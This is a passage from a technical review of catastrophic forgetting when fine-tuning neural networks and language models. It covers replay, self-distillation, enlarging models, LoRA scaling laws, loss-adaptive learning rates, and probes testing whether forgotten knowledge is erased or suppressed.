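The features come from several layers. The distance uses only the target images, so the method needs no pre-training data. The older L2-SP penalty instead measures how far the weights have moved. The table averages the published results over the ten tasks. A positive number in the last column means the other tasks improved.

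| | Accuracy on the target task (%) | Change on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.9 | −4.4 |
| Output layer first | 91.6 | −2.6 |
| Output layer first, with L2-SP | 90.7 | +0.3 |
| Output layer first, with LDIFS | 91.7 | +0.9 |

Protecting the features preserved the old abilities and barely reduced accuracy on the target task, but did not improve it. The ordinary fine-tuning in this comparison started from an output layer built with CLIP from the class names, not from a random one. That removes much of the problem Kumar and colleagues had identified, and may be why training the output layer first did not improve target accuracy here.

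L2-SP retained the old abilities nearly as well as LDIFS but lowered accuracy on the new task by more than a point on average. Two networks can have very different weights and compute nearly the same function, so keeping the weights close to their original values restricts a network more than keeping its features close. The experiment is also evidence that learning does not require forgetting. For example, ordinary fine-tuning on house numbers lowered accuracy on the other tasks by 11.1 points, while fine-tuning with LDIFS lowered it by 0.3 points and came within 0.4 points of ordinary fine-tuning's accuracy on house numbers.

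Models of other sizes and types behaved similarly. All nine models that Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet forgot under ordinary fine-tuning, and the larger models in each family forgot less.

### Replaying web text to learn mathematics

Replay is usually meant to protect old abilities. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) asked whether it also helps the target task. They pre-trained language models of 150 million weights on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. They also trained some of the models on fresh web text during fine-tuning. Every run used 4 billion tokens in total, so models with replay had shorter pre-training. For ordinary fine-tuning, they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the target data.

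They express each gain as data efficiency. A value of 1.87 means that the baseline would need 1.87 times as much target data, or about 7.5 million tokens instead of 4 million, to reach the same loss on unseen target text.

| Data efficiency | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay, one continuous schedule | Replay, with some target data in pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
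| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Code | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

The first column compares replay with ordinary fine-tuning, which starts after the learning rate has fallen to zero and resets the training algorithm's running averages. The other columns use a stronger baseline, with a single learning-rate schedule across pre-training and fine-tuning and a short decay at the end. This baseline improved data efficiency by a factor of 2.8 for instructions, 6.4 for mathematics and 9.9 for code, far more than replay did. Kotha and Liang therefore ask developers to release checkpoints from before the final decay. This request is consistent with the evidence that the decay makes models easier to damage.

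Replay also helped when they fine-tuned existing models with 8 billion weights. They lacked the original pre-training data, so they used similar public data. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct chose the right action on a web-navigation test 32.9% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. Mixing in general instruction data improved accuracy by up to 4.5%, more than mixing in demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset did. When the base version of the model trained on 200 million tokens of Basque, replaying web text improved its answers to Basque questions by up to 2%. Replay requires more computation, since a replay fraction of one half doubles the number of training steps.

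Performance on the target task improved in these experiments, but that may not be because the model kept its knowledge. The researchers measured only the target task, so they cannot say whether the models that retained more also learned more. They suggest that replay may soften the jump in loss during the first steps of fine-tuning or give the model more time to recover from it. They also suggest that replay may reduce overfitting to a small dataset.

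They illustrate the second explanation with linear regression in 400 dimensions, where the target vector is the pre-training vector plus a small random offset. When there are fewer target examples than dimensions, a model that fits them exactly also fits their noise, and mixing in pre-training examples (replay) reduces the damage. But a well-tuned penalty on moving away from the pre-trained vector, the kind Boharon and Dar studied, did much better than replay. Standard weight decay helped little in the language models, but it pulls the weights toward zero rather than toward their pre-trained values.

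Unlearning may also improve a target score by limiting overfitting, so a gain from either method is weak evidence of whether the old knowledge was harmful or useful.

### Putting target data into pre-training

The last column of the table shows the results of moving some of the target data into pre-training, so that the model has to change less later. This more than doubled the benefit for instructions but did nothing for code. When pre-training included three quarters of the code data, replay stopped helping.

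Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, studied what happens to such early knowledge when training continues. They pre-trained models of 135 million and 1 billion weights on web text, trained them on a first task such as music, and then fine-tuned them on a second task such as chemistry. Some models also saw part of the first task's data, at most once, during pre-training.

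In one experiment, the smaller models trained on the music data until they stopped improving. By then, early exposure made almost no difference to their loss on music. But after fine-tuning on chemistry, the models with more early exposure kept more of their ability with music. Two models that look equally good at a task can therefore differ in how easily they forget it.

Another experiment held total exposure fixed, so that every model saw the music data exactly once. Moving data from the second stage into pre-training made the models worse at music immediately after the second stage but better at it after chemistry training. Early exposure therefore improved retention, but it reduced initial performance on the task when data were limited. In wider searches over training settings, early exposure also improved the trade-off between remembering the first task and learning the second, for both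 model sizes.

The researchers explain this with a two-layer linear network like the one Springer and colleagues used, in which pre-training learns the strongest features first and a feature that starts at zero stays at zero. Suppose a feature matters only for music and has a strength of 20 there. If music makes up 2% of the pre-training data, the feature's effective strength is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, which may be enough for the network to learn it. Fine-tuning on chemistry then doesn't change the feature, because chemistry doesn't use it. If the pre-training data contains no music, the network never learns the feature. It then has to learn music by changing features that other tasks also use, and later training overwrites those changes.

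Earlier work that Feng and colleagues cite found that heavier early exposure also improves the task itself. A billion-weight model was trained on a domain dataset of 300 million tokens up to about 33 times during pre-training on 200 billion tokens, then fine-tuned on the same dataset. Its loss on unseen text was 2.0% lower for symbolic music, 1.5% lower for mathematical proofs and 0.8% lower for chemistry than that of a model trained on the data only in fine-tuning. The second model's fine-tuning could repeat the data for as long as that helped, so the gap was not simply due to too few passes. Replay at 10% helped the second model but did not close the gap. With domain datasets of 30 million tokens or fewer, early exposure helped less in long runs and could even hurt, because the model memorised the repeated data.

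### Adding capacity

If a full network has to overwrite old knowledge to make room for new knowledge, a larger one should not need to. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (Adila, Mazzawi et al., 2026) enlarges a pre-trained model before fine-tuning it. In each feed-forward layer, the method duplicates every hidden unit along with its incoming weights, then halves the outgoing weights of both copies. For example, a unit that outputs 3 with an outgoing weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2. After duplication, each copy outputs 3 with a weight of 0.2 and contributes 0.6, so the total is still 1.2. The enlarged model therefore behaves exactly like the original before fine-tuning begins.

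Fine-tuning then trains only the new copies, which have about 60% as many weights as the original model. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion weights on translation, scientific reasoning, science questions and mathematics. They tested the abilities the models had before fine-tuning with WinoGrande, a set of questions about which of two things a sentence refers to.

The enlarged models matched or exceeded ordinary fine-tuning on the new tasks and kept almost all of their accuracy on WinoGrande. Ordinary fine-tuning on translation and scientific reasoning reduced that accuracy to nearly zero. Enlarging only the nine or ten layers that had changed most in a trial run worked as well as enlarging all of them and halved the number of weights to train.

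The size of the contrast is partly due to the test and the training settings. Adila and colleagues tested old abilities only on WinoGrande, where a model that guesses between two options is right about half the time. A score near zero therefore suggests that the model had stopped answering in the expected form, which Jiang and colleagues call superficial forgetting. Adila and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.001 for every method, a hundred times the rate in the Learning With Forgetting experiments. High rates increase forgetting, so a baseline trained at a lower rate would probably have forgotten less.

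Freezing the old weights does not guarantee retention, because the new weights also affect every answer. The model still forgot severely when its new weights started at zero instead of as copies of the frozen originals.

Giving the models extra room mostly produced the same scores as ordinary fine-tuning. If old knowledge seriously limited these models by taking up room that the target task needs, the scores should have been clearly better. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning destroyed old abilities without needing the space.

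### When protection holds a model back

Protecting old behaviour should do harm when that behaviour is wrong for the new task, and Wołczyk and colleagues report a clear case. Kickstarting was the best method in NetHack but failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and the robot task. The pre-trained agents had never seen the early stages of those tasks, so their behaviour there was worthless, and kickstarting's penalty pushed the new agent to imitate it. Behavioural cloning worked because it applied its penalty only in situations the old agent had mastered. They warn that any retention method can stop an agent from improving if the old policy is poor, and that it can be hard to tell where the old policy is worth protecting.

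There is also less reason to protect weak features. Kumar and colleagues found that when the features came from an older pre-training method, MoCo-v1, full fine-tuning could beat training only the output layer when tested on data from a different source. Full fine-tuning could also do better when the training and test sources were very similar, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, although training the output layer first and then the whole model gave the best results on that pair.

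Preserving too much can slow learning even when the old knowledge is good. In experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues, the L2-SP penalty reduced accuracy on German traffic signs from 98.5% to 95.0%. Chen and colleagues also found that it hurt scene recognition. Adila and colleagues got better results on mathematics when they also trained the original incoming weights of each feed-forward layer. As they did this in more layers, accuracy gradually fell on WinoGrande, the task they consider the most demanding, which shows a small trade-off between old and new abilities.

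How much replay helps depends on how the target data relate to the pre-training data. Kotha and Liang found that code, the domain furthest from their web text, tolerated the least replay and gained the least from it in fine-tuning. More replay also sometimes raised the loss when pre-training had already covered most of the target data.

Ni and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts that contradict what it had learned, but none of these studies did. The linear models predict that protecting pre-trained knowledge would hurt most in that case.

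## Measurements of how learning and forgetting move together

Most of the experiments on protecting knowledge compare each method at one or two settings. Other studies fine-tune a model many times and plot each run as a point, with the gain on the target task on the horizontal axis and how much of the older abilities remains on the vertical axis. The best runs lie toward the top right.

### How to read the plot

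Running one method at several settings traces a curve of learning against forgetting. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning gains 10 points on the target task and loses 2 on older tests at a low learning rate, and gains 20 and loses 10 at a high rate. For this method, raising the rate trades 8 points of old ability for 10 points of new ability. If a second method gains 20 points and loses 3, it has a better curve at that level of learning, and at least 7 of the 10 points that ordinary fine-tuning lost were not a necessary result of learning the task. The other 3 may be necessary, or a third method may avoid losing them too.

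One run above the curve is therefore stronger evidence than many runs on it, because runs on the curve don't rule out a better method that nobody has tried. Rofin and colleagues used the same reasoning when they compared learning rates at equal fine-tuning loss.

### Scaling laws for low-rank fine-tuning

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) was an early attempt to describe the curve. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pre-trained weights and adds a trainable correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose width, called the rank, sets the number of trainable weights. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, a rank of 8 means training only 65,536 new ones.

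Kalajdzievski fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 for 260 steps at each of six ranks from 8 to 256, using either instructions or the text of 100 news articles newer than the model. Kalajdzievski measured forgetting as the fine-tuned model's loss when predicting the original model's next-token choices on encyclopedia text. Ordinary test scores can hide such changes. In one run, accuracy on hard school science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model chose a different answer from the original on 32.8% of the questions.

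Forgetting rose in nearly a straight line as the fine-tuning loss fell, and the rank made little difference to the line:

- with instructions: forgetting ≈ 2.05 − 1.73 × fine-tuning loss
- with news articles: forgetting ≈ 3.13 − 1.06 × fine-tuning loss

Lowering the loss by 0.1 thus added about 0.17 to forgetting with the instructions and 0.11 with the news. The lines explain 94.5% and 97.4% of the variation. A second law gives forgetting in terms of P, the number of weights trained, and N, the number of steps:

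forgetting ≈ ceiling − c × [(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ

The other letters are positive constants fitted to the runs. Training more weights or training for longer shrinks the expression in brackets, so forgetting rises, but at a slowing rate. The fine-tuning loss follows the same kind of formula with the sign reversed.

Kalajdzievski concluded that neither stopping early nor training fewer weights avoids forgetting. Even at the smallest rank, fine-tuning made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. The original model refused 32 of 50, the model trained on news refused 24, and the one trained on instructions refused 16.

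These laws are now mainly of historical interest because they describe one model from 2023 and one way of fine-tuning it. The straight line tended to underestimate forgetting at very different ranks and with other fine-tuning methods. All the runs lay on roughly one curve, and the study tested no method designed to depart from that curve, which the paper proposes as the next step.

### Learning rate, rank and drift in newer models

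Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of curve in *CapTrack*, using newer models and a much broader test. They fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 80 billion weights, on legal or medical data. CapTrack is a collection of 28 benchmarks that cover what a model can do, what it does by default and how reliably it follows instructions. Each score is the percentage change from the original model. The breadth matters because a test of general knowledge alone would have missed some of the losses. After legal training, the 80-billion-weight Qwen model did 0.4% better on such a test but 16.4% worse on tasks in other languages.

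For models of 8 to 14 billion weights, a higher LoRA rank improved legal performance and lowered the average retention score. With the 8-billion-weight Llama model, raising the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.00001 had the same two effects at each of three ranks. Merging averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. With every merging recipe, giving the fine-tuned weights more influence improved legal performance and worsened retention. Thede and colleagues conclude that constraints on the whole model cannot separate adaptation from forgetting.

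The same study also compared instruction fine-tuning with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers without straying far from the original model. The results suggest that some of the forgetting was avoidable. Instruction fine-tuning lowered the CapTrack scores by an average of 12.7%, and preference optimization lowered them by less than 3%, even when the researchers matched the training conditions. On a benchmark of legal tasks, preference optimization also gained more than instruction fine-tuning for five of the seven models. But on one medical test, which asks whether a passage describes a cause or a correlation, instruction fine-tuning gained more for all seven.

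CapTrack may count some behavior the model learned from the training data as forgetting. After instruction fine-tuning on legal data, the Gemma models became 39% less verbose, but Thede and colleagues caution that shorter answers may suit some uses. A score that counts every such change as a loss will tend to fall as a model learns its new style, even if the model can still do everything it could before.

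### New facts, old facts and self-distillation

Fine-tuning a language model on facts it did not know makes it give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, measured how this learning and forgetting are linked. They used short questions about countries, capitals, and the language and origin of creative works. They asked the model each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as known if the model was always right and as unknown if it never was. They then fine-tuned a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

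In the first pass or two through the data, the model learned the format of the answers, and its accuracy on facts it already knew that were not in the training data peaked at 93%. As the model then learned the new facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 points. The accuracy stayed near 96% when the training data contained only known facts, so fine-tuning by itself did not cause the drop.

The researchers then froze different parts of the network to see whether the location of the learning mattered.

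| Weights trained | New facts learned (%) | Old facts still correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward layers, output matrices | 8.6 | 91.8 |
| Feed-forward layers, input matrices | 24.2 | 88.3 |
| Feed-forward layers, all | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| All weights | 94.6 | 78.0 |

The more new facts a model learned, the more old facts it lost, whichever weights were trained. This relationship is loose near the top of the table, because training a single attention matrix taught the model almost nothing new and still left 90% to 93% of the old facts correct. In two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, training the attention layers did teach new facts, and it also caused forgetting.

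If the study had stopped there, it would have looked like strong evidence that learning facts costs facts. But Kaplan and colleagues also tried self-distillation, which trains a model to stay close to its own earlier predictions. They trained the model for one pass on known facts so that it picked up the format, and kept a frozen copy as the teacher. They then continued training on all the facts with this loss:

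loss on the correct answers + λ × divergence of the model's predictions from the teacher's

The divergence compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token on the same training examples. The method comes from an earlier one, Learning Without Forgetting, and needs no pre-training data.

A made-up example shows how a model can learn a fact under this penalty. The training data place an invented town, Bergadena, in Greece, while the teacher gives Italy a probability of 50%, Spain 30% and Greece 20%. With λ = 1, and without a sharpening step that the study also used, the loss is lowest when the model gives Greece (100 + 20)/2 = 60%, Italy 25% and Spain 15%. The model now answers "Greece", but raising Greece's probability above 60% would increase the loss, and Italy and Spain keep their 5:3 ratio.

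The next table compares self-distillation with methods that restrict the weights instead of the predictions.

| Method | New facts learned (%) | Old facts still correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 94.9 | 80.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 94.8 | 82.6 |
| EWC, much stronger | 44.4 | 86.9 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8 | 83.4 |
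| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |

The two EWC rows show a trade-off between old and new knowledge, since the stronger penalty kept 4 more points of the old but lost half of the new. Self-distillation achieved a much better trade-off. It scored 1.2 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning on new facts but 12.8 points higher on old ones, so most of the forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning was a side effect of the training method. On the two larger models, self-distillation kept about 95% of the old facts, compared with about 85% for ordinary fine-tuning.

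This weakens the claim that a model must forget in order to learn, at least for facts that do not contradict one another. The old facts concerned different places and works from the new ones, so we cannot tell from this study whether a model benefits from losing knowledge that conflicts with the target task. Training on known facts alone also caused forgetting, cutting accuracy on facts that the model barely knew from about 16% to about 5%.

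Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples of ordinary instruction data, in which facts appear only in passing. The model correctly answered 79.5% of 229 questions about known facts after ordinary fine-tuning and 85.2% after self-distillation. The two models followed instructions about equally well.

### Why similar names cause forgetting

To find out what makes new facts harmful, Kaplan and colleagues taught models the countries of invented places. The places' names either recombined pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena, or were random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The models learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the identifiers by about 4.

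If forgetting happened because the network was full, the model should forget about as much whatever the names look like. The result therefore counts against the capacity explanation, as did the experiment in which Adila and colleagues enlarged the model. It also counts against the idea that the model merely learns to guess, since both sets of names should encourage guessing equally.

The explanation that Kaplan and colleagues favour is interference between similar names. They treat the model as a memory that links a representation of each name to an answer. One update on a new fact then shifts the score of an answer to an old question by roughly

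learning rate × effect on that answer × overlap between the two names' representations

This is a special case of the product of gradients in the formula by Ren and colleagues. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for Milan toward Greece because the model represents the two names similarly. In a test with 10,000 new facts, as the names' average similarity to real cities in the original model fell from 0.71 to 0.64, 0.58 and 0.45, the accuracy lost fell from 10.3 to 7.2, 3.8 and 2.1 points.

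The explanation fits the order of the results better than the amounts. In the theory, forgetting grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap. Taken at face value, the measured similarities give a product of about 1,000,000 × 0.45² ≈ 200,000 for a million identifiers and only about 10,000 × 0.71² ≈ 5,000 for 10,000 realistic names, yet the identifiers caused less forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative and use it only to predict which names cause more forgetting.

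Self-distillation seems to reduce forgetting by preserving the probabilities the model gives to plausible tokens, rather than simply by restraining the model. Matching the teacher on only its 76 most likely tokens at each position cut forgetting from about 10 points to 3, while matching it on 76 random tokens did not reduce it.

### Smaller steps when the loss is high

A lower learning rate reduces forgetting, but it can also leave the new task half learned. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, vary the rate during training instead. They first prove a limit on the damage from one step of plain gradient descent:

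rise in the loss on old tasks ≤ C₁ × η × √L + C₂ × η² × L

Here η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch of training examples, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. The limit exists because a short step can change an old prediction only a little, and the length of the gradient is at most proportional to √L. At a constant rate, the limit is highest early in fine-tuning, when the model still does badly on the new data. The researchers keep the main term constant by setting

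η = κ / √L

where κ is a constant that the user tunes. At a loss of 4 the rate is κ/2, and at a loss of 0.25 it is 2κ, four times higher. In practice they use a running average of the loss and cap the rate. This reverses the usual schedule, in which the rate peaks early and then decays.

Tests of the schedule, called FINCH, covered two models and three target tasks: instructions in Galician, chemistry questions, and facts about invented authors. The table gives the results for the invented-author task, with old abilities measured as the average change in points on four general tests.

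| | Qwen3-4B, new task (%) | Qwen3-4B, old abilities | Llama-3-8B, new task (%) | Llama-3-8B, old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5 | – | 52.8 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Small learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| Skip difficult tokens | 53.8 | +0.6 | 50.8 | −3.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| Loss-adaptive rate | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

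A small constant learning rate keeps the same trade-off between learning and forgetting, while the adaptive rate matches the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning with little of the forgetting. Skipping tokens that are difficult for the model prevented forgetting in the Qwen model only because it prevented learning. Those tokens include the names of invented authors, and the model cannot learn the facts without them.

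Over all six combinations of model and task, the average changes add up to a loss of 61.9 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.9 with the adaptive rate, which Prashant and colleagues report as 93% less forgetting. But this sum lets gains on one test cancel losses on another. With the adaptive rate, the Llama model in the table still lost 4.2 points on HellaSwag, and the Qwen model's confidence became less well calibrated, though less so than after ordinary fine-tuning.

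These results support the schedule more strongly than the proof does. The proof gives only an upper limit on the harm a step can do, and many steps may do far less. It also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, whose step sizes depend much less on the length of the gradient.

### Forgetting from a teacher's style

A simple classifier can forget an old task even when nothing in the new task contradicts it. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the same answer can take several forms, such as "4" and "four". Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy its teacher's form, while reinforcement fine-tuning rewards any correct answer the model produces, whatever its form.

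Their model scores each possible token and outputs the highest-scoring one. On some old prompt, suppose "4" and "four" each score 1.0, and the wrong answers "5" and "five" each score 0.6. Fine-tuning on a new task, with a teacher who prefers digits when the answer is five, might raise "5" by 0.7 on this prompt and lower "five" by 0.7. The wrong answers still average 0.6, but "5" now scores 1.3, so the model gets the question wrong even though it has learned only a preference about form.

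Liang and colleagues prove that this can happen even when all of the teacher's answers are correct. The model starts with no errors on the old task and no preference about form. The new task follows the same rule but uses different prompts, whose average is not zero, and the teacher's preference is stronger for one of the two possible answers than for the other. Supervised fine-tuning then causes errors on both tasks for a limited period of training, while reinforcement fine-tuning causes none. With continued training in small enough steps, the errors from supervised fine-tuning fade to zero.

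One simulation covered eight tasks in a row, with six forms for each answer. When updates were averaged over very many prompts, supervised fine-tuning caused forgetting at every learning rate, and reinforcement fine-tuning caused none. The gap disappeared when the teacher had no preference or when the average prompt was zero, as the theory predicts. With only 25 prompts per task, both methods forgot, but supervised fine-tuning forgot more at every rate.

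Forgetting does not help in this model, because performance on the new task drops too. But the model is a linear classifier that outputs a single token, whereas a real language model has strong preferences about form before fine-tuning begins. Evidence from larger models is indirect. Thede and colleagues found that GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, caused about as little average forgetting as preference optimization in mid-sized models. It did make some of them worse at following instructions and formats, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of style.

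### A general definition, and the case for moderate forgetting

The measures so far all need a test of some old ability, or a copy of the original model to compare with. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, define forgetting without reference to any particular task. Let a model make predictions, treat them as if they were new data, and train it on them. These data contain nothing that the model has not already learned, so if its predictions change on average, it has lost information:

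propensity to forget over k steps = divergence between the model's current predictions and its average predictions after k updates on its own simulated data

The researchers copied a network several times, trained each copy for up to 40 steps on answers sampled from its own predictions, and averaged the results.

For example, suppose a learner has seen the equivalent of 7 heads and 3 tails from a coin and predicts heads with probability 0.7. If it simulates another flip and updates on the result, its estimate rises to 8/11, or 0.727, after a head and falls to 7/11, or 0.636, after a tail. It simulates heads 70% of the time, so its average estimate is 0.7 × 0.727 + 0.3 × 0.636 = 0.7, and it has forgotten nothing. If the learner also moved its estimate a tenth of the way toward 0.5 after each flip, the average would be 0.68, and it would count as forgetful.

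Sanati and colleagues prove that a learner that follows the rules of probability exactly, like the first one, never forgets in this sense, however much its predictions change. Adapting to new data therefore does not, in principle, require forgetting. Gradient descent does not follow those rules exactly, and the networks they tested forgot even when the task never changed.

They then tested how forgetting relates to learning speed. They trained networks on a regression task, varying either the number of weights or the momentum (a setting that carries part of each step over into the next), and measured efficiency by how quickly the training loss fell. The most efficient networks had a moderate propensity to forget, and those that forgot much less or much more learned more slowly. They report that with other architectures, larger datasets and other settings, learning efficiency also did not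 consistently rise or fall as forgetting increased. They conclude that approximate learners, which include all neural networks in practice, must use forgetting to adapt.

The correlation shows that the network that forgets least isn't always the one that learns fastest, so tuning these settings only to minimise forgetting would be a bad choice. But it doesn't show that forgetting made the better networks faster. Momentum affects how far the weights move. With too little momentum, a network barely changes, so it neither learns nor forgets much, and with too much, training becomes unstable, so the network forgets a lot and learns poorly. Efficiency would therefore peak at moderate forgetting in such an experiment even if forgetting didn't help the network learn.

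The efficiency measure also covers only training loss on the current task. It does not capture accuracy on new examples or whether losing knowledge from an earlier stage of training helps a later one.

A better test would reduce forgetting by some other means, keep the remaining settings fixed, and check whether learning slows down. The self-distillation experiments come close to this. With λ = 1, the model learned new facts about as fast as in ordinary fine-tuning and forgot far less. When Kaplan and colleagues raised λ to 1.5, it forgot even less but needed considerably more passes through the data to learn the new facts. Self-distillation could therefore remove most of the forgetting in this model before it slowed learning.

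## Tests of whether forgotten knowledge is erased or suppressed

After fine-tuning, a model may fail a question it used to answer. Its test score is the same whether its weights no longer hold the answer (erasure) or still hold it while the model produces something else (suppression).

Whether forgotten knowledge is erased or suppressed matters for the argument that forgetting helps. If the weights still store the old knowledge, a gain on the target task cannot come from capacity freed by deleting it. Researchers look for suppressed knowledge by changing the prompt, reading the model's internal activations, and retraining briefly to see how fast an ability returns.

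### Prompts and the task a model infers

A language model has to infer what task it should do from the wording of its input. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2023) proposed that fine-tuning skews this inference but leaves the model's abilities in place, according to the summary in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025). *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2023 study for the finding that a different prompt can restore lost abilities.

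For example, suppose a prompt favours an old task over a new one by 9 to 1, and fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the new task by 30. The odds become 9 to 30, so the model does the old task only 23% of the time, although its ability to do that task is unchanged. If another prompt originally favoured the old task by 1,000 to 1, the odds are still 33 to 1 after fine-tuning, and the model does the old task 97% of the time.

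*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) studies a simple case of this conflict with linear regression. A small attention model is pre-trained on regression tasks, fine-tuned on one fixed rule, and then tested with worked examples of the opposite rule, in which every coefficient's sign is reversed. Fine-tuning all the weights led to larger errors on the opposite rule than fine-tuning only the value matrices, which determine what information attention passes on, so how closely the model followed its prompt depended on which weights were fine-tuned.

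Fine-tuning can also lock a model into one answer format. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, trained a model with 13 billion weights to answer "True" or "False" when asked whether one sentence follows from another. After 300 steps, the model also answered 90% of trivia questions with "True" or "False", even though the prompt contained a worked example. After 500 steps, it did the same for more than 99% of requests to translate into German. Some of the forgetting in *Learning With Forgetting* was of this kind.

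Larger and newer models show milder forgetting. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models, with up to 32 billion weights, before and after further training. Models trained further on code might answer a question about a US president and then add lines of code, often containing other answers, which made the intended answer hard to extract. Worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. They caution that their forgetting score may partly measure a failure to draw out knowledge the model still has.

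However, worked examples do not always help. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four chat models of 7 to 13 billion weights on three series of tasks. In all 12 combinations, fine-tuning lowered general test scores more when the prompt contained five worked examples than when it contained none. After a series of classification tasks, the average score of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 fell from 46.6 to 27.0 with examples and from 42.2 to 37.7 without.

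They still attribute most forgetting to the model activating the wrong function rather than to overwriting. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten attention heads that most affect whether a model performs a task correctly from examples. A penalty that kept these vectors stable during fine-tuning reduced forgetting. Some abilities also recovered on their own. One model's score on counting objects fell to 67% of its original value after the second task, then rose to 122% after two more, though the later tasks may have retaught the skill.

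If a prompt restores a lost ability, the knowledge survived fine-tuning, but failure to restore it is inconclusive because fine-tuning can also damage the model's use of prompts.

### Reading information from the activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a frozen network's activations to test whether they contain particular information. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) uses probes to distinguish shallow forgetting, the drop in the network's own accuracy on an old task, from deep forgetting, the drop in a probe's accuracy. If the network's accuracy falls from 80% to 20% while the probe's falls from 82% to 75%, shallow forgetting is 60 points and deep forgetting is 7, so most of the loss comes from how the output layer uses the features.

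In experiments on image classifiers, pre-trained networks showed negligible deep forgetting. Networks that started from random weights showed more, but replaying a few old examples generally prevented it. Restoring the networks' own accuracy took far more replay.

*Lost or Hidden?* (Filus, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) examines forgetting in image classifiers in finer detail. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. Many features that had been active on an old task became inactive after training on the next one. A linear map from the new activations to the old ones, fitted on data from the old task, recovered a large share of the inactive features. In a sequence of ten tasks, the recoverable share tended to shrink as tasks accumulated, so some knowledge was also being erased.

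Weight decay can erase suppressed knowledge. Lanzillotta and colleagues argue that what remains of an old task lies in directions that the new task does not use. Once the network has fully fitted the new data, nothing counteracts the decay in those directions, so what remains there slowly shrinks. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, halving it would take about 690,000 steps, far more than in most fine-tuning runs.

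Probes can find information that the model no longer uses, and because they learn from labelled examples, they may succeed with features that the old task never taught. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that several methods for unlearning a class of CIFAR-10 photographs reduced the network's accuracy on that class to zero, but a probe still recognised the class 70% to 83% of the time. Some of the probe's accuracy could come from features that help the network recognise the other nine classes. The paper treats probing as a useful but incomplete check.

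In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition networks on one language and then switched abruptly to another. In the early layers, probes identified German speech sounds better in networks that had moved from German to French than in networks trained only on French. Networks that had moved from English to French also beat the French-only ones, despite having no training on German, suggesting that general features contribute to the advantage. Across six pairs of languages, networks previously trained on the tested language still did better than those first trained on a different language.

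### How fast an ability returns

Retraining tests use an old measure from memory research called savings. If a learner reacquires forgotten material faster than it first learned it, some of the original learning must have survived. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, applied this idea to small transformers that had learned, among other tasks, to count how often the letters a, b or c occurred in a string. They then fine-tuned the networks to count only b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a network could get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

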